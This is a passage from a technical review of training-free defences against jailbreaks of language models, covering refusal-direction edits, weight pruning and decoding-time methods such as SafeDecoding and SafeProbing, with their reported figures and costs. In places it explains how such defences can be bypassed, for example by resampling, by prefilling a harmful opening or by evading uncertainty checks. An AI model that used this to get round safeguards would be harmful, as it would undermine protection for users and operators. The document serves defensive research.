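A direction estimated from a few dozen prompts might reflect the topics or wording of those prompts. Abu Shairah and colleagues varied the number of prompt pairs for Qwen 2.5 3B. A single pair raised refusals of plain harmful requests from 89.8% to 99.1%, and between 10 and 100 pairs the rate stayed between 96.6% and 99.5%. A direction computed from English prompts also raised Yi 6B's refusals of harmful requests in Arabic from 35% to 78%, so the direction cannot depend only on English wording. Because these tests used plain requests, and the Qwen model already refused nine in ten of them, they are weaker evidence about how many prompts an edit needs to stop jailbreaks.

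The choice of prompts seems to matter more than their number. When Abu Shairah and colleagues computed directions for the Dolphin models without the safety system prompt, three of the four models refused fewer harmful requests after editing. The Mistral version's refusal rate fell from 64.4% to 47.8%. Editing a model that seldom refuses can therefore make it refuse even less.

There is less evidence on larger models, and it is less encouraging. Si and colleagues found that only about half of the training-free methods they surveyed had results for models with 12 billion parameters or more. On Qwen 2.5 32B, the largest model that Abu Shairah and colleagues edited, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell only from 83.3% to 72.6%. The 32B model's refusal direction was probably not the problem, because it worked better on the 14B model than the 14B model's own direction did. Large models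 also don't seem to resist steering in general. Li and colleagues found that, under one template attack, a steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction changed attack success about 1.5 times as steeply in the 32B Qwen model as in the 7B one. The edit may have been too weak for the larger model.

A permanent edit acts on every token of the prompt, the reasoning and the answer. An edit that is harmless in a short reply could therefore distort a long calculation in a reasoning model, which may write thousands of tokens of working before it answers. *First Token Matters* (2026) instead adds the refusal direction to a reasoning model only at the first token it generates, with a strength that a small trained network sets for each input. Sun and colleagues did edit two reasoning models, but to shorten the reasoning, not to improve safety.

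## The case for pruning weights

Many companies already prune their models, setting some of the weights to zero in the hope of saving memory and computation. Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) argue in *Pruning for Protection* that pruning can also make a model harder to misuse, which would give these companies protection without extra work. They pruned three chat models and found that the one with the most safety training refused more jailbreaks afterwards, while its scores on most standard tests hardly fell. Pruning needs no further training and adds no computation when the model runs.

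### How Wanda chooses weights

The obvious way to prune is to remove the weights closest to zero. Wanda, the method that Hasan and colleagues used, also takes account of the inputs that each weight multiplies. The operator runs some sample text through the model and records the inputs to every layer. The weight $W_{ij}$, which connects input $j$ to output $i$, then gets the score

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2 ,$$

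where $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ over all the tokens of the text, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. A weight adds its own value times its input to the output, so the score measures how much the weight contributes over the whole text.

Suppose that four weights feed one output.

| Weight | Norm of its input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| −0.1 | 10 | 1.0 |
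| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |

At 25% sparsity, Wanda removes one of the four weights. It removes the third, even though the second is the smallest, because the second multiplies a very large input. Wanda compares only weights that feed the same output, so every output loses the same share of its weights. The calculation uses no gradients, so Wanda is training-free in the strict sense.

### More refusals from Llama 2

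Hasan and colleagues put together 225 harmful tasks, 45 in each of five categories such as cybercrime and hate speech. They placed each task in ten jailbreak templates, which gave 2,250 prompts. They pruned the attention layers of three models with about 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2 Chat, Vicuna 1.3 and Mistral Instruct v0.2) to 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity. On Llama 2, pruning the attention layers worked better than pruning the feed-forward layers or the whole model.

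A fine-tuned language model sorted the answers into refusals, incomplete attempts and correct answers. Incomplete attempts and correct answers both counted as successful jailbreaks, so a pruned model could not appear safer just by answering badly.

Llama 2's refusals rose by 8.5% on average across the five categories. The benefit peaked at 20% sparsity, and at 30% the model resisted jailbreaks less well than before pruning. Vicuna improved moderately and Mistral did not improve. Hasan and colleagues connect these differences to safety training, since only Llama 2 had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Mistral refused least before pruning. On this view, pruning can only strengthen a tendency to refuse that the model already has.

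The cost to Llama 2's abilities was small at 20% sparsity.

| Llama 2 7B Chat | Unpruned | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.3% | 48.1% | 47.5% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K | 19.7% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 15.5% |
| Finding a number in a long document | 52.2% | 52.6% | 52.0% | 48.7% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | 6.94 | 7.02 | 7.16 | 7.26 |

The MMLU scores support Hasan and colleagues' conclusion that there was no significant loss, but the GSM8K scores support it less well. At 20% sparsity the model solved about 8% fewer of the mathematics problems than before pruning, which could be partly chance, and at 30% it solved about a fifth fewer.

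### Why pruning might help

Hasan and colleagues explain the extra refusals as regularisation. A regularised model depends less on accidental details of its training data, so it copes better with unfamiliar inputs, and a jailbreak template is an unfamiliar input. They offer four measurements on Llama 2 and on a simpler model:

- Pruning sharpened the model's attention, so that each token drew on fewer of the earlier ones. The effect levelled off at 20% sparsity.
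- The words of the harmful task paid more attention to one another and less to the template around them. This share also peaked at 20%, as the refusals did.
- The pruned model found jailbreak templates more surprising than the original did, even when the two models found the bare task equally predictable.
- In linear regression with correlated inputs, using Wanda to remove 30% of the coefficients reduced the error on new data in 11 of 12 settings.

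This evidence is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it. Attention and refusals peak at the same level of sparsity, but Hasan and colleagues compared only four levels. In the regression test, pruning improved results by about 2% at most, and the task involves no refusals, so it can't show whether pruning strengthens them.

Mistral may also have gained nothing simply because pruning hardly changed it. At 20% sparsity, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 3.1% for Llama 2 and 2.7% for Vicuna, but by only 0.05% for Mistral. The models that changed most also gained most, so their gains could be due to safety training, the larger disturbance from pruning, or both.

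### Ten prompts and seven refusals

Two further tests seem to support the claim, but both are weak. In the first, Hasan and colleagues ran an automated attack using ten harmful requests. It succeeded on 4 against the unpruned Llama 2, 5 at 10% sparsity, 4 at 20%, none at 30% and 4 at 40%. They report the result at 30% as statistically significant (p = 0.03).

Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a different answer. If pruning made no difference, the chance that all four successes would fall in the same group of ten is

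$$p = \frac{2\binom{10}{4}}{\binom{20}{4}} = \frac{420}{4845} \approx 0.09 .$$

The reported value matches a normal approximation, which is unreliable with so few prompts. Hasan and colleagues also tested four levels of sparsity, which made a striking result more likely to arise by chance. The level that did best here, 30%, was the one at which the pruned Llama 2 did worse than the unpruned model on the templates. Ten prompts are too few to show whether this was luck or whether, as Hasan and colleagues suggest, a stronger attack calls for stronger regularisation.

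The other test put harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used list, into the templates. The unpruned model refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts, and the model at 20% sparsity refused seven more. Even if the prompts were independent, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 30% of the time. The unpruned model already refused 99.6% of the prompts, so this test could hardly have shown a large benefit.

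The case therefore rests mainly on the 2,250 prompts, and mostly on one model. Because those prompts reuse ten templates, they provide less evidence about new jailbreaks than 2,250 separately written prompts would.

### Does pruning save memory?

Pruning is appealing partly because companies already prune models to make them smaller. But setting a weight to zero does not by itself shrink a model, because ordinary software stores a zero like any other number. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) used Wanda to set half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to zero, and the model still took up 20.39 gigabytes of graphics memory and ran only 2% faster.

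Removing two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that some graphics processors can exploit, made the model 72% faster but still saved no memory. Its MMLU score fell from 61% to 28%, close to guessing. Other set-ups may do better. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports memory savings of 10% to 20% at 25% sparsity.

Attention layers hold about a third of Llama 2 7B's weights, so the best setting for safety removes only about 6% of the model. A company that prunes for efficiency will want to remove far more, so it cannot count on the benefit Hasan and colleagues found.

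### Safety after pruning in newer models

Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) mainly show in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* that a supplier can build a model that behaves well until a customer prunes it. For comparison, they also pruned untampered models and counted how many of 300 harmful requests each one answered.

| Harmful requests answered | Unpruned | Wanda, 20% | Wanda, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
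| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.7% | 9.3% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 6.7% | 16.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.0% | 2.3% | 3.7% |

At 20% sparsity, the number of harmful requests answered rose in some cases and fell in others, by two to five. At 50%, Qwen and Llama answered more than twice as many harmful requests as before pruning.

Light pruning had similarly mixed effects in a test on six models. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed the 10% or 20% of weights closest to zero and sent each model 100 harmful requests without jailbreaks. They conclude that compression systematically degrades safety, because the pruned models answered up to 14 requests that the originals had refused.

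However, they also report how many verdicts changed in either direction, and subtracting the newly answered requests from that total gives the number of new refusals. At 20% sparsity, Llama 3.2 1B answered 14 requests that it had refused before but refused 10 that it had answered. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 4 and 7. Across the six models, the net change at 20% ranged from five fewer refusals to three more, and at 10% no model refused fewer requests overall. Li and colleagues detected refusals by keyword, so some of these changes may be only in wording. Their figures suggest that pruning changes which requests a model refuses more than how many it refuses.

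The effect of heavier pruning on safety depends a lot on the model. In a study by von Rad and colleagues, after Wanda removed half the weights, Llama 3.1 8B scored 101% of its original result on a set of safety tests, while Qwen 2.5 7B scored only 77% of its original result. But Llama's score on the math benchmark GSM8K fell from 77% to 19%.

A further problem with reasoning models is that a jailbreak can fail because the pruned model is no longer able to carry out the task. Yang and colleagues tested three such models at 25% sparsity with two sets of 50 jailbreak prompts, rating the harmfulness of each answer on a six-point scale. On the first set, pruning with Wanda lowered the average rating from 2.92 to 2.88 for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 3.18 to 3.12 for a 32-billion-parameter one, but raised it from 3.46 to 3.60 for QwQ-32B. Where ratings fell after compression, the models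 had mostly tried to comply and failed, so this protection would disappear if the attacker asked for something easier.

None of these studies pruned only the attention layers, the setting that worked best for Hasan and colleagues. Still, nothing in them suggests that general pruning reliably makes newer models safer.

### Pruning aimed at unsafe answers

Wanda looks for weights that matter little for ordinary text, and any effect on safety is a side effect. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, adapted it to look for weights that contribute to unsafe answers:

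1. Collect answers from the model and have Llama Guard 4 sort them into safe and unsafe. Keep 32 varied examples of each kind.
2. Compute every weight's Wanda score twice, once over the unsafe answers ($S_u$) and once over the safe ones ($S_s$), ignoring the prompts.
3. Divide one by the other, with a tiny $\epsilon$ to avoid dividing by zero:

$$I = \frac{S_u}{S_s + \epsilon} .$$

4. Find the weight matrix with the highest scores, remove the top 10% of its weights, and repeat until at least 3% of the model's weights are gone.

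Suppose an input has a norm of 6 over the unsafe answers and 2 over the safe ones. A weight of 0.5 on that input scores 3.0/1.0 = 3, and a weight of 0.1 also scores 0.6/0.2 = 3, because the size of the weight cancels out. In effect, the method finds inputs that are unusually active during unsafe answers and prunes the weights applied to them.

The method needs no gradients. On Mistral 7B, a quick version took under eight minutes and 18 gigabytes of graphics memory. A slower version, which compares several possible sequences of cuts, took 41 minutes and gave the results below. The last column shows the result for the most successful of four jailbreaks.

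| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Quality, out of 10 | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 | 54.0% → 21.8% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 | Not tested |
| Mistral Small 23B | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 | Not tested |
| Qwen 1.5 7B | 8.0% → 0.7% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 | 51.0% → 25.0% |
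| Gemma 7B | 5.7% → 1.0% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 | 25.8% → 9.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 | 68.2% → 43.0% |

These gains are much larger than those from general pruning, and at least some come from refusals rather than broken answers. Mistral 7B's refusals of harmful requests rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. Careful selection of the weights also matters, because removing 3% of them evenly in a single pass cut the quality score to 2.70.

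Pruning has large drawbacks, though. The pruned Mistral 7B refused nearly half of the harmless requests that looked dangerous, and every pruned model lost between 0.4 and 1.5 points of quality. On the same model, a long safety prompt did better in some respects: it stopped all the unsafe answers, held the best jailbreak to a success rate of 8.3% and left quality at 7.33. But it refused 60% of the harmless requests, and its 775 extra tokens more than doubled prompt-processing time. Pruning's advantages over the prompt on this model are speed and somewhat less over-refusal.

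The figures for unsafe answers may also make the method look better than it is, because Llama Guard 4 both chose the examples for pruning and judged the results. In Meta's own tests, Llama Guard 4 caught only 69% of unsafe content. A second judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with 84% of its verdicts.

### How few weights matter

All 27 matrices that the search pruned in Mistral 7B write to the residual stream, as do the matrices that ROSI edits. The weights that matter most may be a tiny fraction of those in these matrices. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, multiplied each weight by a gradient to estimate how much removing it would disrupt harmful answers. They spared weights that ordinary tasks also need. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 of 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful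 answers under several strong jailbreaks.

Pruning reduced harmful answers even when the model's refusals were disabled, and the model then often produced incoherent text instead of harmful help. Pruning weights chosen from examples about malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful answer seem to depend on some of the same weights.

Orgad and colleagues present this as insight into how models work, not as a defence ready for use. The method needs gradients, so it is not strictly training-free. The pruned models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless questions about money. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the old behaviour, so the knowledge was still there. The method also failed on Mistral 7B Instruct once refusals were disabled, but it worked well on models with more safety training. This is some indirect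 evidence that pruning works best on models that already have such training.

Refusal also seems to depend on few weights. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Boyi Wei's team that traced safety behaviour to under 3% of a model's weights. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, warn that removing a small number of neurons can undermine that behaviour. They fine-tuned models to depend less on those neurons, which cut the success of some attacks by up to 90%, but a developer who cannot retrain a model cannot do this.

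This concentration may explain why general pruning has such uneven effects. Wanda scores the importance of weights using sample text that usually contains few refusals, so it could remove some of the weights that produce refusals without visibly hurting performance on ordinary tasks. In tests by von Rad and colleagues, how much ability a compressed model kept was almost uncorrelated with how much safety it kept (rank correlation −0.04 across 17 combinations of model and method). Anyone who prunes a model for speed should therefore repeat the jailbreak tests on the pruned version and keep the original weights in case it does worse.

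## The case for intervening as each word is chosen

Steering, weight edits and pruning all change what the model computes. A decoding defence instead changes how the software picks each word from the probabilities the model produces. This can work because a jailbreak seldom removes refusal from the model's options. *SafeDecoding* gives the example of Vicuna under a gibberish-suffix attack, where "Sure" is by far the most likely first word, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which often open refusals, are still among the top candidates. The defender only has to make one of these more likely than "Sure". Each word's probability depends on the words before it, so an answer that starts with "Sorry" usually continues as a refusal.

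The intervention can therefore be very short. If it stops after a word or two, the unmodified model writes the rest of the answer, which should protect both quality and speed.

### How SafeDecoding picks the first two tokens

SafeDecoding uses a second model, the expert, which is a copy of the original with extra training in refusal. Xu and colleagues put 36 harmful queries to the original model, had GPT-4 pick out the clear refusals, and fine-tuned the copy on those. The fine-tuning takes less than a minute, but it means the method is training-free only in the loose sense.

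For each of the first two tokens of an answer, the software then does the following:

1. It runs both models and ranks each model's tokens by probability.
2. It goes down the two rankings until they have at least five tokens in common, and keeps only the shared tokens.
3. It gives each shared token $x$ the score

$$P(x) = p(x) + \alpha\,\bigl(p'(x) - p(x)\bigr) ,$$

where $p$ is the original model's probability and $p'$ the expert's.

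4. It rescales the scores so that they add up to one, and picks a token.

From the third token on, the original model writes alone.

The shared set excludes tokens that only one of the models ranks as likely. Xu and colleagues trained the expert on the model's own refusals because training on text from another source can shift the expert's token choices so far that the few shared tokens make no sense in context.

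With $\alpha = 1$, the score would equal the expert's probability. Xu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3, which moves the score past the expert's probability, further from the original model's. The table shows the effect for two invented prompts, with only two shared tokens to keep the sums short.

| Prompt | Token | Original | Expert | Score with α = 3 | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
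| Jailbreak | "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 18% |
| Jailbreak | "Sorry" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Cake recipe | "Sure" | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 93% |
| Cake recipe | "Sorry" | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 7% |

In the jailbreak example, even the expert gives "Sure" a higher probability than "Sorry". But its margin is smaller than the original model's, and tripling the difference between the two models puts "Sorry" ahead. For the cake recipe, the two models give nearly the same probabilities, so the answer still opens with "Sure".

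The outcome also depends on how the software picks each token. Xu and colleagues always took the highest-scoring token, which in this example is "Sorry" every time. Many chatbots instead pick at random according to the probabilities, which would give "Sure" an 18% chance on each attempt. An attacker who sent the same jailbreak ten times would then have about an 86% chance of getting "Sure" at least once. Xu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when they allowed more randomness.

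### Results on Vicuna, and on later models

Xu and colleagues tested the method on five models with about 7 billion parameters each. On Vicuna it worked very well, while a perplexity filter in the same tests stopped only the gibberish suffixes.

| Vicuna 7B | No defence | SafeDecoding | Expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish suffix | 100% | 4% | 8% |
| Fluent prompt evolved by a search | 88% | 0% | 8% |
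| Prompt rewritten by another model | 88% | 4% | 18% |
| Ready-made template | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 6.70 | 6.63 | 3.46 |

Generation took 7% longer on Vicuna and 3% longer on Llama 2. Llama 2 lost somewhat more quality, with its MT-Bench score falling from 6.38 to 6.07.

The last column supports using the expert only briefly. On its own, the expert refuses many harmless requests, which halves its MT-Bench score, and it stops fewer attacks than the combination does. Xu and colleagues also tried the expert as a filter, asking it whether each prompt was harmful, but the evolved prompts still succeeded 70% of the time and the template 98%. The expert's word probabilities evidently contain information about these attacks that its direct answers do not.

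The attack success rates come from phrase matching, which favors SafeDecoding because the method puts refusal phrases at the start of the answer. Xu and colleagues report that in 31 of 250 responses the model refused and then agreed to help, and phrase matching would count those as refusals. They also had GPT-4 rate the harm in each answer from 1 to 5. On Vicuna these ratings fell to between 1.08 and 1.44 under the six jailbreaks, so most of the refusals there were real. On another model, Guanaco, the template attack's success rate was 2% by phrase matching, but the average harm rating was still 2.54.

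The method also depends on the model having some tendency to refuse. Against Dolphin, whose developers fine-tuned it to ignore safety rules, the template attack still succeeded every time, and the success rate of a set of ready-made attack prompts fell from 89% to 65%.

Later tests by other researchers are much less favourable. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* ran SafeDecoding against seven jailbreaks, with Llama Guard 3 as judge. Average attack success fell only from 69% to 67% on Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 88% to 81% on Mistral 7B. The evolved fluent prompts, which SafeDecoding had stopped completely on Vicuna, still worked 81% of the time on Qwen. The success rate of an attack that uses examples of compliance rose from about 6% to 33%.

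*SafeAligner*, which proposes a competing method, found moderate gains from SafeDecoding. On a scale from 1 (highly unsafe) to 5 (completely safe), the average score rose from 3.15 to 4.02 for Phi-3 Small and from 1.83 to 2.39 for Qwen 1.5 7B. On prompts in other languages, the Qwen model stayed at 1.00, the lowest possible score.

A change of judge can't explain a gap this large, since GPT-4 had also found little harm in the defended Vicuna's answers. A better explanation may be that the expert, trained on refusals of only 36 plain queries, misses newer attacks. SafeDecoding's formula multiplies the difference between the two models, so it has no effect if a jailbreak fools the expert as thoroughly as the original. The researchers who retested the method also had to train their own experts for these models, and they kept the default settings, which Xu and colleagues had studied on Vicuna.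 Better tuning might recover some of the loss, but a developer who wants a defence that works off the shelf should not expect the Vicuna results.

A developer who cannot train anything could perhaps use an expert model that someone else has trained. Xu and colleagues trained one from Vicuna with refusals from several models, and it protected Llama 2 and Guanaco about as well as the experts trained for those models did. But all three models divide text into the same tokens. If the expert had a different vocabulary, the software could not compare its probabilities with the deployed model's one by one.

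### Contrast with a badly behaved version of the model

*TrajGuard* (2026) points out that most decoding defences need a trained helper of this kind. SafeAligner needs two, one trained to be safe and one trained to be harmful, and adds the difference between their probabilities to the target model's probabilities.

In *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024) get a harmful reference without any training. They run the same model a second time with a reversed system prompt, which tells it to be unhelpful and unsafe, and subtract $\lambda$ times the resulting logits $z^{\text{rev}}$ from the normal logits $z$.

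Suppose "Sure" has a logit of 5 and "Sorry" a logit of 4 under the normal prompt, which gives "Sure" a probability of 73% if these are the only options. Under the reversed prompt, the logits are 6 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, "Sure" falls to $5 - 0.5 \times 6 = 2$ and "Sorry" to $4 - 0.5 \times 1 = 3.5$, so "Sorry" has a probability of 82%.

Unlike SafeDecoding, ROSE intervenes at every token, so it can still act if the answer turns harmful halfway through. It also runs every query through the model twice. The ROSE paper reports safer answers on all the models tested, mostly on plain harmful questions.

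The subtraction also affects harmless text. Where the reversed prompt makes no difference, $z^{\text{rev}}$ equals $z$, and the subtraction leaves $(1 - \lambda)z$. At $\lambda = 0.5$ this halves every logit. The most likely token stays in first place, so the output doesn't change if the software always takes the top token. If the software picks tokens at random, halving the logits has the same effect as doubling the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, and the text becomes more erratic. Above $\lambda = 1$, the order of the tokens would reverse, ranking the least likely token first. Zhong and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0.5$ worked best for written answers and that performance was lower at $\lambda = 1.1$.

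ROSE also relies on the reversed prompt to bring out bad behaviour. Zhong and colleagues found that the more a reversed prompt damaged the model's safety, the more subtracting it helped. A well-trained model may ignore such a prompt, which leaves little to subtract. Si and colleagues suspect this is why ROSE did poorly on Llama 3.

The same arithmetic can make a model less cautious. Si and colleagues' survey describes Self-CD, a 2024 method that compares a model's logits under a safety-promoting prompt with those under a neutral one. Amplifying the difference should produce more refusals, and subtracting it should produce fewer. The survey lists over-refusal among the things Self-CD was tested for, so contrasting logits may also help a developer whose model refuses too much.

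### A fixed shift with an adjustable strength

Yang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LightDefense*, avoid running a second version of the model for every token. They take 26 harmful prompts, each with one refusal and one harmful answer, and average the model's probabilities over the first few tokens of each kind. The difference

$$D(x) = P^{+}(x) - P^{-}(x)$$

is positive for words such as "sorry", which are commoner in refusals, and negative for words such as "sure". At the start of each new answer, the software adds $\alpha D(x)$ to the probability of every candidate. This is a steering vector applied to words instead of activations, and with a fixed $\alpha$ it would have the same fault of pushing harmless requests towards refusal.

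Yang and colleagues therefore set $\alpha$ separately for each prompt. They change the prompt slightly in several ways, compare the model's outputs, and compute an uncertainty score $U$ between 0 and 1, which is low when the outputs agree. In their data, harmful prompts had lower uncertainty (correlation −0.86). The strength is

$$\alpha = \begin{cases} \beta\, e^{\tau - U} & \text{if } U \le \tau \\ 0 & \text{if } U > \tau , \end{cases}$$

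where $\tau$ is a threshold and $\beta$ sets the overall scale. In one example, a jailbreak asking for help with fake news scored 0.32 and got a strength of 5.51. A similar request about ordinary news scored 0.76, so the defence stayed off.

On Vicuna, each of five attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time. The model still answered 96.2% of harmless requests, compared with 92.2% under SafeDecoding. But Yang and colleagues tested only Vicuna and Llama 2, the two models on which SafeDecoding also looked excellent.

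The link between harm and certainty is also questionable in general. A model will answer the harmless question "What is the capital of France?" in much the same way however the user words it. An attacker who found a harmful prompt that produced varied answers would disable the defence completely.

### Writing, checking and rewinding

RAIN, a method from 2023, has the model draft some text and score its own draft for safety. If the score is too low, the software rewinds to an earlier token, makes the continuations that scored badly less likely, and has the model continue differently. It repeats this process until a draft passes.

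Rewinding requires no training, and unlike methods that adjust only the first few tokens, it can correct an answer at any point. However, it is slow. If a jailbreak makes 90% of continuations harmful, retrying at random would take ten attempts on average to find an acceptable one. RAIN's memory of bad continuations should reduce that number, but Si and colleagues still left RAIN out of their tests because it took too long. Another weakness is that the model checks its own continuations after the jailbreak has already misled it. *CARE* (2025), a more recent method, combines rollback with an introspection step.

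### Why the first words are not enough

Safety training seems to teach models to refuse at the start of an answer, but very little about stopping later. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models the opening of a harmful answer and letting them continue. Without this opening, the models refused nearly every harmful request. After 25 tokens of it, refusal rates fell below 10%, even for recent models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but was below 25% after 100 tokens.

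SafeDecoding needs little extra computation because it relies on the first words of an answer, where two tokens can decide the rest. This reliance also gives an attacker two ways around the defense. First, where the interface lets the user supply the opening of the answer, SafeDecoding acts too late, because the likely next tokens all continue a harmful sentence and there may be no refusal word among them to promote. Second, the attacker can get an answer that opens innocently, or even with a refusal, and then turns harmful, as in the 31 responses that refused and then agreed.

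Later checks also have more information to use. Zhang and colleagues compared a model's activations during harmful answers, many of them responses to jailbreaks, with those during harmless ones. The two groups overlapped immediately after the prompt but separated as the answers grew longer, provided that the researchers read the activations in the right place.

More training can teach a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 2 9B trained this way, and it still failed about half the time after 500 harmful tokens. Fifty steps of ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions undid most of the improvement.

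### Renewing the refusal in mid-answer

Zhang and colleagues' alternative needs no training. A chat model's input contains a marker that opens each of the assistant's turns, and safety training has taught the model to refuse harmful requests right after it. Every 100 tokens or so, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation, inserts the marker again and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the answer stops and the user gets the refusal. Otherwise the software discards the extra tokens and the original answer continues.

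A second version replaces the 20 tokens with a linear probe that reads the model's activations at the inserted marker. The probe has to be trained, so this version is training-free only in the loose sense. The table compares both versions with the trained model and with asking the model whether its answer so far is harmful. The ranges cover four sets of harmful requests.

| Gemma 2 9B | Refusals after 500 harmful tokens | Harmless XSTest prompts refused or flagged |
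|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0–1% | 14.0% |
| Trained to refuse in mid-answer | 47–61% | 12.8% |
| Asking whether the answer is harmful | 95–99% | 20.6% |
| Inserted marker | 79–94% | 6.2% |
| Inserted marker with probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

For the last three methods, the right-hand column counts answers that a check flagged, so those figures are not directly comparable with the refusal rates above them. Even so, the untrained marker raised far fewer false alarms than the direct question did, but it missed more harmful answers.

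The inserted marker can only restore a tendency to refuse that the model already has. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusals to over 95% even after 500 harmful tokens, but it did less for weakly trained models such as a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and colleagues note that the marker version does not need access to activations, so it can work on some models that a developer reaches only through an interface. The interface must accept the marker or an equivalent. A check every 100 tokens can detect harm only after the model has written it, so the user may see a few harmful sentences before the answer stops.

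### Probing for a disclaimer

SafeProbing, the method proposed in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing*, starts from a different observation. Models that have just given harmful help sometimes add a warning that it is illegal. The method tests how close the model is to adding one. At random points in the answer, the software temporarily appends "Note that this is" and measures how readily the model would continue with "illegal and unethical":

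$$L = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(d_i) ,$$

where $d_1, \dots, d_n$ are the tokens of that phrase and each probability takes into account everything before it. A low $L$ means that the warning fits. If $L$ falls below 2.0 at any check, which corresponds to an average probability of about 14% per token, the software stops the answer and returns a fixed refusal.

In a jailbroken answer about identity theft, $L$ was 4.37 after the innocent introduction, fell to 0.16 after the first piece of harmful advice, and rose to 5.29 after a closing paragraph on how people can protect themselves. A check of the finished text would have missed the harm. On Qwen 2.5 7B, checking only at the end blocked 29% of one strong attack's attempts. Checking at a fifth of all tokens blocked 96% but slowed generation by 48%, while checking at one token in twenty blocked 93% and slowed it by 12%.

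These figures come from a version in which the checking model had some fine-tuning. The untrained version did nearly as well on Qwen, where it blocked an average of 90% across three attacks, compared with 93% with fine-tuning. It wrongly stopped 23 of the 250 XSTest answers, compared with 18. The gap in blocking rates was wider on Mistral 7B, at 87% compared with 98%. Using a threshold of 1.0 instead of 2.0 cut the false alarms on Qwen to 10 but let through a quarter of the attacks.

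An attack that disguises the harmful request was harder to catch. The untrained version blocked only about half of its attempts on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and GLM-4 9B, though this is still far more than the 8% to 18% that failed without any defence. The result suggests that the signal depends on how openly harmful the text looks, which an attacker can partly control.

*TrajGuard* also monitors the answer as it is generated, but it tracks how the model's activations change instead of testing a phrase, and it needs no trained safety model. All three methods are less simple than SafeDecoding because they have to keep checking until the answer ends. They are also closer to output filters than to a change in word choice, because they mostly stop an answer instead of guiding it.

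### Models that reason before they answer

SafeDecoding is designed to act on the first two tokens of a model's output. A reasoning model writes a long passage of working before its answer, so those tokens belong to the reasoning and may well be "Okay, so", whatever the model goes on to do. SafeDecoding would therefore act in the wrong place. An operator could apply it at the start of the final answer instead, but by then the model may have worked out the harmful content, and a user who can see the reasoning would already have it.

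Models that reason may still need such defences, even though reasoning gives them a chance to identify a harmful request before they answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that reasoning has only a limited effect on whether the model refuses. Retraining the model to reason about safety changed its behaviour more, but mainly by making it refuse too much, with little increase in real deliberation.

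Operators can also intervene in the model's reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two simple methods from earlier work. The first, making the model skip its reasoning, can improve its resistance to jailbreaks. The second, writing safety instructions into the reasoning, worked better than putting them in the user's prompt, perhaps because the model attends more to its own reasoning than to the prompt.

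Suppressing a model's reasoning can make it less accurate. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) tested a defence that shortens the reasoning of models that handle both images and text. Accuracy on mathematical problems fell by 15% on one model and 17.6% on another. The paper's own method, which steers only the early steps of the reasoning, preserved the models' accuracy.

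*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* suggests that reasoning seldom changes a model's decision to refuse or comply. If so, the model has largely decided near the beginning, and a brief early intervention could work on reasoning models too. The success of early steering fits this account. But the intervention has to change the direction of the reasoning, and choosing the right words for that is harder than making "Sorry" more likely. Later checks are also still needed, because Zhang and colleagues found that gpt-oss and the small DeepSeek model, both of which reason before answering, rarely recovered once they had started a harmful answer.

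## Which method resists jailbreaks best, and what it costs in capability

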